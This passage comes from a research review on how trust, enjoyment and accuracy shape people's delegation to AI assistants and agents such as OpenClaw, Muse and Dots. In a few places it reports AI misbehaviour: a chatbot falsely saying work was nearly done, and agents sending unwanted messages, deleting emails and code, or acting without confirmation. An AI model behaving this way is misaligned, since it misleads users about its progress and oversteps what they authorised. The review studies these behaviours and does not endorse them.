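| Doctor | 45.3% | 24.1 points | 7.2 points (life satisfaction) |

Trust in online information was the strongest predictor for every role. Optimism about one's future was associated with differences of 5 to 11 points. The researchers had expected loneliness to matter most for companionship, but it was associated with a difference of only 0.2 points. They suggest that people understood "companion" in many ways, which is likely because the statement was about support with day-to-day tasks.

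The paper describes its trust question inconsistently. It says that answers ran from 1 ("completely distrust") to 5 ("completely trust"), but then says that higher scores indicate *less* trust. If the second description were right and the researchers had overlooked it in their analysis, the main result would be backwards, and the people most suspicious of the internet would be the keenest on AI doctors. The second description is more likely a slip, though only the original data could settle it. The labels on the scale agree with the way the paper reports its results, and a 24-point effect in the opposite direction would be hard to believe.

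The question was also about trust in information people see online rather than trust in AI, and someone could trust what they read online but not a machine that makes a diagnosis. People who tend to agree with statements would look willing in all four roles, and answers about the four roles were closely correlated. The same tendency could explain some of the differences between countries, which were large, nearly 30 points even after the researchers adjusted for trust, mood and gender. All the measured predictors together, including which role the question was about, accounted for only 14% of the variation in willingness.

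People answered the survey in July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT was released, when few people had used anything like an agent. The survey measured mood but not whether people enjoyed AI, and being satisfied with life is very different from enjoying a chatbot.

### Willingness that fell over ten months

Researchers surveyed more than 1,000 Americans in six waves over ten months and found that people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it, according to a summary by WRKdefined, a podcast network. Willingness fell most for personally meaningful tasks and stayed fairly stable for professional writing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people delegated out of habit, since they should then become more willing the longer they use AI. The summary doesn't include the size of the fall.

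It doesn't name the researchers either, but the study is very probably one by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a six-wave project on people's willingness to delegate tasks and disclose information to AI. According to Henestrosa (2025), *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, the waves ran from September 2024 to July 2025 and the starting sample was 1,007 Americans, about three quarters of them AI users.

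The institute's researchers used a four-point scale adapted from Lubars and Tan to ask people how much AI help they wanted with eight pieces of writing, including a work email, a job application, a birthday invitation and a condolence card. Help with writing gives an AI little authority, because a person can read the text before sending it.

The podcast summary calls the decline "calibration", meaning that people learned how far to rely on AI. The pattern doesn't fit that explanation especially well. An AI that can write a good formal letter can presumably write a passable birthday invitation, yet people took back the personal tasks. They may have decided that a card to a friend should come from them, however good the AI's version was. Or the novelty may have worn off, as UTAUT2 would predict. Calibration also implies that people's views of AI became more accurate, and showing that would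 require testing the AI's writing as well as asking people about it.

Part of the decline could also be due to people dropping out of the survey. Henestrosa counts only 514 people in the last wave, about half of those who started. If enthusiasts were more likely to drop out, average willingness would fall even if nobody changed their mind. But a separate survey also found a decline. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares answers from before and after the boom on decisions such as medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. In most scenarios, far fewer people afterwards wanted AI to make the decision with a human stepping in only when needed. Hiring was the exception, with the share rising slightly from 17.7% to 20.1%.

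This seems to conflict with Wheeler's finding that people who had used AI for a task wanted more automation of it. However, people choose which tasks to try AI on, and they probably start with those they are happy to give up. Their willingness to automate a task may therefore have led them to use AI for it, rather than the other way around.

Researchers could learn much more about enjoyment from the IWM data. IWM's *Database API Reference* (2025) lists people's enjoyment of their favourite AI, their trust in it and their preferred level of delegation, all measured in every wave. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a suitable method, which subtracts each person's own average from their score in each wave. Suppose Ruth's enjoyment averages 5 out of 7 and reaches 6 in March. Her score for March is then +1, and researchers can check whether she wants to delegate more than usual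 in May. Because the method compares each person only with themselves, respondents who rate everything highly don't distort the result. Ehrhardt uses it to test whether changes in usefulness and creepiness predict later trust, and whether changes in trust predict later delegation. Adding enjoyment to that analysis wouldn't prove causation, but it would provide better evidence than a survey taken at a single moment.

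### Using a chatbot without trusting it

Some people keep using AI after it has let them down badly. Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025 (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). Participants recorded videos of notable experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices.

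Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable of shaping their own lives, and this feeling often outweighed concerns about accuracy. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It reported several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She still told the researchers, "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore". She credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult, which mattered more to her than one lost presentation. Sal, a medical student, said "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place" after laughing off investment advice based on an invented figure.

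Beacock and colleagues conclude that theories based on trust can't adequately explain how people use chatbots. That may be true of continued use, but it doesn't follow that it's true of delegation. Sal can use a chatbot he doesn't trust as long as he treats its answers as suggestions, but he would have much more to lose if it could buy shares for him. Another participant, Teddy, accepted a small chance of error when a mistake would do little harm, which suggests he would be more careful when a mistake could do more harm. Rhonda relied on the chatbot for an important presentation to investors and kept using it afterwards, but Beacock and colleagues don't say whether she would trust it with another one.

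The sample also favours the conclusion, because a study of daily users, like Mittal's study of frequent users, is likely to miss people who gave up after a serious error. Google funded the study and makes one of the chatbots in it. Feeling more capable also isn't quite the same as enjoyment. For some people, such as Liam, who fixed a door with AI's help, it seems to have been mostly a belief that AI was useful. For others, it was closer to the pleasure of being encouraged. Sheilagh, a musician, said, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth."

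### Whether stated trust is partly liking

In the surveys, trust appears to be the main driver of delegation, but people who say they trust an assistant may partly mean that they like it. Wheeler's results offer some evidence against this. People's trust in AI differed between mental health and travel planning, which would be surprising if trust were only a fondness for AI. Their general attitude to AI also predicted almost nothing once the model included trust.

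Neither point is decisive. People can like AI for one task and not for another, and the survey measured each person's general attitude only once, so that measure couldn't explain why the same person answered differently about different tasks. And if a favourable attitude is what makes people trust AI, controlling for trust hides the effect of attitude, just as controlling for habit could hide the effect of enjoyment among the DeepSeek students.

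Other findings suggest that trust depends on more than competence. In the first wave of the IWM study, Luther and Kimmerle, in *Handing over the Pen?*, found that people were readier to delegate writing to AI that seemed trustworthy and human-like. Whether they thought it intelligent made no significant difference. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* describes an experiment in which people reported more trust in a medical chatbot when it looked more human and when it replied with empathy. Neither feature shows that the advice is correct, but people may reasonably want empathy from someone who gives them medical advice, so the extra trust may reflect more than liking.

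Enjoyment could produce the link between trust and delegation in two ways. It could make Ruth trust her assistant more, which could lead her to let it do more. Or it could raise her trust rating and the amount she delegates separately, with neither affecting the other. In that case, trust and delegation could still be strongly correlated. If enjoyment correlated at 0.7 with each, they would correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Correlations of 0.7 are plausible, since enjoyment was at least that closely tied to perceived usefulness and intention among the DeepSeek students.

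A survey that doesn't measure enjoyment can't show whether people delegate to an assistant because they trust it, or whether liking it leads them both to trust it and to delegate. Suppose Ruth sees a list of the mistakes her assistant made last month. If she delegates because she trusts it, she will start reading its drafts again. If her liking for it explains both, she may say that she trusts it less and still let it send her email.

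## Experiments that vary accuracy or mood

In an experiment, researchers can set how often an AI is right, or put people in a good mood before they use it, and then record how much authority people give it. They can come close to showing Ruth her assistant's mistakes and watching what she does, which they can't do with a survey.

### One assistant with three levels of accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 American adults the same simulated assistant for three kinds of task: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance, setting its accuracy at 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Everyone did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order, for a total of 7,200 rounds.

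In each round, participants chose whether to answer the question themselves or let the AI answer. Then they saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one. Finally, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in themselves. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

This is delegation in the strict sense, because participants could not check the AI's answer before submitting it, but they gave the AI authority over only one small question at a time. Unlike Ruth, they kept learning how accurate the AI was, because they saw its answer even when they had answered the question themselves.

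### How far a belief should move

The researchers compared the changes in people's beliefs with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. That amount depends on how firmly the person already holds the belief. To measure this firmness, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong.

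Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant's next answer will be right. She says that a right answer would raise this to 73% and a wrong one would lower it to 63%. The gap between those figures is 10 points, or 1/(9 + 1), so she is treating her starting belief as if it came from nine earlier answers. After answer number t, her belief should change by

(result − current belief) / (9 + t)

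where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the first answer is wrong, the change is (0 − 0.70) / 10, or −0.07, which takes her to 63%. If the next one is right, the change is (1 − 0.63) / 11, or about +0.03, which takes her to 66%.

Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far (0.52) as the formula prescribes. At that rate, Ruth would drop from 70% to about 66% after the first mistake instead of 63%. After seven wrong answers to ten grammar questions, she would still estimate the assistant's accuracy at about 59%. The formula gives 49%, so even someone who followed it exactly, starting with Ruth's confidence, would overrate an assistant that is right 30% of the time.

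"Half" may exaggerate how slowly people changed their beliefs. The benchmark depends on answers to hypothetical questions, and many people's answers made little sense. For example, some implied that a mistake would raise their opinion of the AI. The strictest checks left only 3,430 changes of belief to analyse. Looser checks gave similar figures, from 0.47 to 0.49, but careless answers to the hypothetical questions would on their own push the estimate below 1.

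### How closely delegation followed accuracy

People delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in themselves. If someone would otherwise have delegated half the time, a 10-point increase in their belief about the AI's accuracy would raise that to about 55%. With that belief held constant, 10 points more self-confidence would lower it from half to about 46%.

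People also delegated roughly in line with the assistant's real accuracy, handing over fewer grammar questions than travel or picture questions. Their stated beliefs don't fully explain this. Among people who gave the AI the same chance of being right, the odds of delegating were 3.2 times as high for a picture question as for a grammar question. A 60-point difference in belief was associated with a similar odds ratio of 3.0.

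Biswas and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that people rely on AI "primarily based on subjective beliefs rather than objective performance". People formed those beliefs partly by watching the AI perform, so controlling for belief hides much of the influence of performance. The gap between pictures and grammar might also reflect accuracy that people had noticed but hadn't put into their ratings.

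The AI was always bad at grammar and always good at pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task. People may have kept the grammar questions for themselves because they found them easy or liked them, rather than because the AI was inaccurate. The study's main measures include confidence and trust, but not enjoyment of the tool or the task.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* avoids this problem by varying the number of errors within one kind of task. In this 2026 experiment, people predicted whether an AI tool would succeed at making various diagrams, and saw it make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use it to earn a reward. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Reliability therefore affects how much people want to use a tool, but five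 times as many errors lowered the average bid by less than a quarter. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

### Whether beliefs carry over to the next task

If Ruth's assistant is good with email, she may assume it is good with invoices too. In the three-task experiment, people who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks had little in common.

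Some of this carry-over must come from people who rate everything highly. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, it fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. That method probably underestimates it, because there are only two comparisons per person and they aren't independent. Someone who starts the second task with a high opinion of the AI tends to finish it with one.

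The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. People who had just seen the AI get 90% of picture questions right started their next task about 5 points more optimistic than people who had just seen it get 30% of grammar questions right. Because the order was random, people's general optimism can't explain the difference. The effect of one task seems to carry over to the next, but 5 points is small next to a 60-point difference in accuracy.

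### Advice with missing steps

Most people who use AI don't see the correct answer straight afterwards. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied this situation in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered a $10 prize for the most complete plan for each event. They gave participants advice from a 2024 version of ChatGPT after secretly deleting important steps from it. They warned participants that the AI could make mistakes.

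In one study, 200 people could ask to see the advice, and they did so on 81% of events. In the other, the researchers assigned 300 people at random to get advice or not on two of their four events. ChatGPT scored the plans.

| Average result | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, people's own choice | 27% | 55% |
| Deleted step included, people's own choice | 30% | 15% |
| Completeness, random assignment | 44% | 56% |
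| Deleted steps included, random assignment | 25% | 18% |

The randomised study is the fairer comparison, because people who turn down advice may differ from those who want it. Advice made plans more complete overall but made people less likely to include steps the advice left out. About a quarter of the advised plans in that study were more than 80% similar to the AI's text. Copying was reasonable, because the prize was for completeness and the advice was more complete than most people's own plans. But participants could see the text and edit it freely, so a chance to review a draft doesn't mean that someone will notice what is missing.

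Seeing the advice also raised people's confidence in the AI by about 0.24 standard deviations, even though nobody had told them whether the advice was any good. So people can come to see an AI as more useful just because its answers look plausible.

Colombatto and colleagues also report that advice increased people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. On average, people who got advice ended up no more confident than people who didn't (p = .999). The effect of advice varied with how confident people were at the start, but this result was only just significant (p = .042). People who started one standard deviation below average finished about 0.11 higher if they got advice, and those who started one standard deviation above average finished about 0.11 lower.

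The extra confidence in the AI didn't detectably last until the next event that people planned alone, unlike the beliefs in the three-task experiment. Two pieces of advice may be too few to change a general opinion, especially without feedback. The studies didn't test whether people enjoyed getting the advice, so we can't tell whether those who copied it were having more fun or just saving effort.

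### Mood and liking

In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) used video clips to put people in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with help from a fictitious automated system. At five points, she measured how much they liked the system, trusted it, relied on it and thought it accurate. Happier people liked and trusted it more throughout. Early in the task, only liking significantly predicted how much people relied on the system, but later trust predicted it instead.

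This fits UTAUT2's prediction that enjoyment matters most early on. But Merritt manipulated people's mood, not how much they liked the system. People who found the X-rays difficult might have both liked the system and relied on it because they needed help. Perceived accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance, but it could still have affected reliance through trust.

*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026), a dissertation that Merritt supervised, tested the effects of happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear, again with an X-ray screening aid. The experiment induced some of these emotions, but they had no significant relationship with trust or reliance. People's general tendency to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

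*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving experiment that varied both mood and accuracy. In it, 48 students wrote about a happy memory, an angry memory or the previous day, then sat in a simulated self-driving car with a small robot beside them. Each student drove once with a robot that was always right and once with one that got a third of its information wrong. Neither mood nor reliability significantly changed how often students followed the robot's requests to take the wheel.

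There are several reasons why this result reveals little about delegation:

- The writing task didn't make the happy group significantly happier.
- The robot made three requests per drive, and the average number of takeovers was at least three in every combination of mood and reliability. Almost everyone was already complying, so there was little room for an increase.
- The robot's mistakes mostly concerned details, such as whether an obstacle was a quarter of a mile or three miles away. A driver could sensibly take the wheel either way.
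- Following the robot meant taking control back from the car, so a more obedient driver was giving the automation *less* authority.

The effect in the paper's title is also narrower than it sounds, because it rests on one statement about "emotional investment" in the relationship with the robot. The overall score for affective trust didn't differ significantly.

In all three experiments, the mood came from something other than the tool. Ruth might be in a good mood because a wedding went well, which is different from being in a good mood because her assistant is fun to use.

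### Making the tool itself more pleasant

Changing the tool is a more direct approach, but the change may not affect enjoyment. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) compared different styles of humour in a chatbot with a serious version and a control version, and found no significant difference in enjoyment. Satisfaction was lowest with aggressive humour (2.77), and friendly humour (3.51) scored no higher than seriousness (3.69). Researchers therefore need to check that people enjoy the "fun" version more.

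In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) varied an assistant's tone while keeping its arguments the same. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should follow its experts' advice and set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project. The assistant then argued against the experts, either neutrally or with greetings, praise and emojis. Most people who had first approved the budget then rejected it, and the friendly tone made no detectable difference to how many did. The researchers deliberately chose a question with no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a friendly tone makes people miss mistakes.

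There are hints that enjoyment might increase the authority people give AI tools, at least for some personas. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several chatbots that gave community health workers a mixture of right and wrong advice. The workers accepted 90% of the wrong advice from ASHA-Friend-Bot, significantly more than from a neutral version. But a persona can make advice seem more familiar or relevant without making it more enjoyable.

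Asking people about their reasons probably won't settle whether enjoying an AI tool affects how much authority they give it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how a chatbot's warmth affects reliance. Only seven participants mentioned warmth in their comments, and four of them held it against the chatbot. Warmth could still have influenced people who didn't mention it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared, over a month, AI that sought a relationship with its user and AI that avoided one. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking AI 11 percentage points more engaging. Its appeal then faded, while people's ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. A half-hour experiment may therefore measure enjoyment at its peak, before people have had time to form a habit.

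### An experiment that crosses enjoyment with accuracy

No published experiment seems to have varied an AI tool's enjoyability and its accuracy independently and then recorded how much people delegated to it. The basic design would need four versions of Ruth's assistant: pleasant or dull, and right about 95% or 80% of its replies. Researchers would assign each user one version at random and count the replies that she let it send unread. These invented figures show how the results could separate three explanations:

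| Version | Only accuracy matters | Only enjoyment matters | Enjoyment makes people overlook errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, 95% right | 60% unread | 60% unread | 60% unread |
| Dull, 95% right | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Pleasant, 80% right | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Dull, 80% right | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An experiment that tested only accurate assistants couldn't distinguish the first explanation from the last, because enjoyment would appear to make no difference under either one.

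The pleasant and dull versions would have to make the same mistakes on the same emails. Researchers couldn't just train one model to be friendlier, because models trained for warmth made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on consequential tasks, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). They could write the replies in advance, as Biswas and colleagues did, and vary only how the assistant talks to its user. Researchers should also ask users to estimate the assistant's accuracy. If the pleasant version led people to delegate more only when it also raised that estimate, enjoyment would probably be increasing delegation by increasing trust.

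If each person made a single decision, the experiment would need about 770 people to detect a difference between 50% and 60% at the usual standards for statistical significance and power. Detecting a 10-point difference in the effect of enjoyment between accurate and inaccurate assistants would take about four times as many. Recording many decisions from each person would reduce these numbers, but 48 students would still be too few to rule out a modest effect.

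To separate enjoyment from habit, the researchers could let people use the pleasant assistant for two months and then make it dull without changing its accuracy. Other users should get an equally noticeable change that doesn't affect enjoyment, such as a new layout, because any change might make people pay attention again. If users like Ruth went back to reading their drafts when the assistant became dull but not when the layout changed, that would be good evidence that pleasure had been keeping them from checking.

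## OpenClaw, a personal agent with wide access to its users' computers

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 and renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, explains that it works with a separate AI model. The user picks a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw adds instructions for breaking a goal into steps, connections to other software and a memory of past work.

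Ruth's assistant went from drafting emails to sending them unread over three months. An OpenClaw user can give the agent access to files, messages and online accounts, and let it run any command on the computer, in a single afternoon. Excitement, curiosity and the demands of the set-up can all play a part, so it is hard to tell which of them led the user to grant this access.

### Naming the agent and giving it the keys

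Setting up OpenClaw in early 2026 was a bit like creating a character in a game. The reporter who wrote Scientific American's *OpenClaw* had to choose a name, a personality (one option was "ghost in the machine") and a "vibe", such as warm, chaotic or calm. The reporter had no pressing need for an assistant, but soon had it download and install transcription software, then set up whatever it needed to make phone calls. A friend planned to give his own agent, Samantha, a preloaded card with a $100 limit as an experiment. The article also quotes technology editor Federico Viticci, who called OpenClaw "the most fun and productive experience I've had with AI in a while". We can't tell from this remark whether the fun or the productivity mattered more.

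The same article quotes a security specialist, Jamieson O'Reilly, who warned that agents like this need to read files, use passwords and run commands to be useful. A Cisco employee trying to give OpenClaw orders through iMessage, for example, found that the connection required full disk access and permission to control the Messages app, which felt like "granting a master key to something designed to act autonomously".

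The employee, who works on AI security, decided against it. They gave OpenClaw a separate user account with limited powers, kept its tools in an isolated part of the system and started with low-risk jobs. OpenClaw still impressed them, mostly by turning a five-hour video into a transcript, a summary and usable slides. Cisco sells products for controlling AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in stories about caution, but this one shows that someone can be excited about an agent and still limit its access.

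### Lobster fever

OpenClaw's logo is a red lobster, and people in China called setting up the agent "raising a lobster". On a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers installed the agent for students, retirees and office workers. Gordon reports that China's big cloud companies released their own versions and that local governments offered grants to businesses building on it. Engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install it at a customer's home or office, and charged again to remove it if the customer changed their mind.

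People gave different reasons for wanting OpenClaw. A 60-year-old retired electronics worker hoped it would organise his knowledge of the industry and told Reuters it could help with "many practical things" (*OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers*, 2026). Gordon quotes an executive who described a more casual attitude among his Chinese friends: "It's there anyway, I may as well use it." That sounds more like curiosity or convenience than excitement.

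Official warnings began before the queues, when China's industry ministry found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings but didn't ban the software, according to Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent*. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some notices banned it and others required prior approval. The national cybersecurity authority warned against using it uncritically, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*, and the ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

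One user reported that an agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage, and other agents reportedly deleted emails and code. These reports show that such failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

The craze soon cooled. In less than a month, many people without technical skills had found that running an agent took too much time, effort and money, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

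### What users believed about it

Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. In Du's model, beliefs about the agent lead to a favourable attitude or to distrust, which then affects whether people intend to keep using it. The coefficient on intention was 0.49 for attitude and −0.22 for distrust. The last column below shows the product of the coefficients along each path.

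| Belief about OpenClaw | Feeling it predicts | Coefficient | Indirect effect on intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is better than the alternatives | Favourable attitude | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| It is intelligent | Favourable attitude | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| It adapts to me | Favourable attitude | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| It is risky | Distrust | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| It threatens my privacy | Distrust | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| I can't see how it works | Distrust | 0.19 | −0.04 |

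People's intention to keep using OpenClaw was more closely tied to the benefits they saw than to their worries. On average, they scored slightly above the midpoint on privacy concern (3.21 out of 5) and perceived risk (3.18), but 3.90 on intention to continue. The Philippine survey about an imaginary "super assistant" had a similar result.

Du didn't measure enjoyment. The closest measure is attitude, which covers whether people think using OpenClaw is "a good idea", have a favourable opinion of it and like the idea of using it. Someone could agree with all three because they enjoy using the agent or because they find it useful. The survey also didn't ask which files or accounts people had connected, so it measures acceptance of OpenClaw rather than how much authority people give it.

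Du's model may overstate the importance of feelings because it has no direct path from usefulness to intention. If both attitude and relative advantage can predict intention directly, Du's published correlations give attitude a coefficient of about 0.46 and relative advantage about 0.36. So among people with equally favourable attitudes, those who thought OpenClaw was better than the alternatives were keener to continue using it. These coefficients are uncertain because the same correlations imply about 0.65 for attitude in Du's own model, while the paper reports 0.49.

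### Time saved and the work of watching

Reddit posts provide more detail about what people did with the agent. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments written between 31 January and 26 April 2026 and used a language model to pick out first-hand accounts. For each of 73,093 posts, the model identified the main value at stake, such as autonomy, privacy or affordability, and classified whether the user's experience had met it. It also identified a consequence for the user in 44,767 of them.

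| What the post described | Posts | Share in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Cost in money or computing | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| The work of supervising | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

People were mostly satisfied when they wrote about what the agent delivered and mostly dissatisfied when they wrote about supervising it. Part of this contrast comes from how the categories were defined. The "risk" category covers harm that people suffered or expected, so posts in it were almost bound to be negative. Also, few people would bother to post that checking on their agent had been no trouble. Ma and colleagues conclude that supervision is a burden inherent in delegation, but the posts are not enough to support that claim.

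The researchers also read 240 excerpts closely. Some users kept giving the agent access to more things, including one who was arranging "a phone number, and access to a debit card". The benefit people described was often free time rather than better work. This benefit resembles the relief students felt when AI solved a hard assignment, and it could make people want to delegate more even if they didn't enjoy using the agent.

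Other users set limits. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, and another let it handle outreach emails under the rule that "nothing sends without a human". Ma and colleagues found that people generally decided how much access to give the agent when they installed it, not during a task. At that point, they could have had little or no experience of how reliably it would do their own work.

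Their later experience was mixed. Posts about autonomy and similar values were positive 77.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for posts about dependability. In the excerpts, people who complained of repeated failures usually switched to another model or asked less of the agent, and few gave it up. This doesn't establish that users extend access to agents they know to be unreliable, because the satisfied and dissatisfied posts may come from different people, and the researchers had no logs showing how well any agent had performed.

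They also did not measure enjoyment separately, but put emotional reactions of every kind, from delight to frustration, in one category. Based on the published percentages, this category holds about 4,200 posts, and the value was met in about 43% of them, compared with 56% of all posts that described a consequence. So people who wrote mainly about their feelings were unhappy more often than not. However, each post could have only one outcome, so a post from someone delighted that the agent had finished a job may well have been counted as a completed task instead.

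### Delegation regret

People can change their minds about what an agent should do without asking once they watch it act. In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
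|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because it went to someone else and nobody could take it back. The researchers had meant the assignment check to have the highest stakes, but there the agent only gave advice, which the student could verify before submitting anything. This fits the wish for "bounded autonomy" in the survey of 289 Americans.

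Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent went beyond what the user would have authorised, even though it did the job well. One student said the agent had done "a good job" with the email but that letting it send without a check was risky. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without being asked, although the schedule was useful.

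The email case is a little odd, because the task was to have the agent send the email. One student admitted telling it to send, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. This isn't necessarily inconsistent. Ruth might tell her assistant to answer a customer and still want to see the reply first, because she can't approve wording that hasn't been written yet.

The quality of the work may also have contributed to the regret. The email also got the lowest success rating, so some students may have trusted the agent less because it wrote a mediocre email. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, and the version of OpenClaw in the study sent emails without a preview. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation, but the researchers had prompted them to name a problem by asking what was most confusing or risky about the task.

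Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students thought OpenClaw was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 thought it was more capable. None ruled out using it, though nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. The researchers didn't ask whether it was fun. They had set up the agent's access themselves, so the study shows what authority the students wanted it to have, but not what they would have given it on their own laptops.

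### Why people gave it so much access

Excitement probably does more to explain why so many people installed OpenClaw than how much access they gave it. Anyone who wants to text the agent through iMessage has to give it access to the whole disk, however excited they are. People who had an engineer install it for them may not have known that they could limit its access the way the Cisco employee did.

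People also plausibly install OpenClaw and give it access because it is useful. The retired electronics worker wanted practical help, Du's respondents valued its advantage over other tools, and many Reddit users were glad of the time it saved them. But people who grant access on the first day are relying on an expectation that the agent will be useful, and they can't yet know how often it makes errors.

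Curiosity is harder to separate from enjoyment, since trying something new is often fun. The difference might show later, if a curious person disconnected the agent after a weekend while someone who enjoyed its company kept it running. Researchers could have studied this at the end of lobster fever by counting how many people who lost interest removed the agent's access and how many only stopped talking to it. The people who paid for removal evidently took the access back, but their reasons could have been fear, cost or boredom.

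A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of the set-up process from the effect of excitement. Researchers would give people the same agent with one of two installers, one asking for every permission at the start and the other asking for each when a task first needed it. They could also let half the users in each group playfully choose the agent's name and personality, and give the other half a plain form. After a month, they would compare which accounts and files each group had connected.

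### Dots and Muse

Large companies have since released agents that need less technical skill. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. It can send emails and help with shopping, and it runs in a private virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software. Muse makes a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it. A separate agent called Sentinel checks for actions the user hasn't approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*).

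More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer seem to have used it regularly. Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people gave it at least one instruction a week.

OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, also appeared in September. Each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so it doesn't have to run on the user's machine as OpenClaw does. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and to Europe. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI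 said that its "eager early adopters" on the $100 plan had helped make Dots more reliable. OpenAI also has its own test of agents on errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

Muse and Dots could help show how much the set-up matters. If people connect their email and payment cards to these products as readily as OpenClaw users gave it access to their disks, even when they can add one account at a time, then an installer that requires full access at once can't be the main reason people grant broad access.

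## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Most of the evidence on delegation so far comes from what people said they did or would do, but Anthropic has records of how Claude Code's users responded when the agent asked for permission. The company has a commercial interest in people using the agent more, and it decides which figures to publish.

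### What a prompt asks

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent needs to run some tests. It shows the command and waits for an answer. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and turn off prompts for similar commands, or refuse. In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

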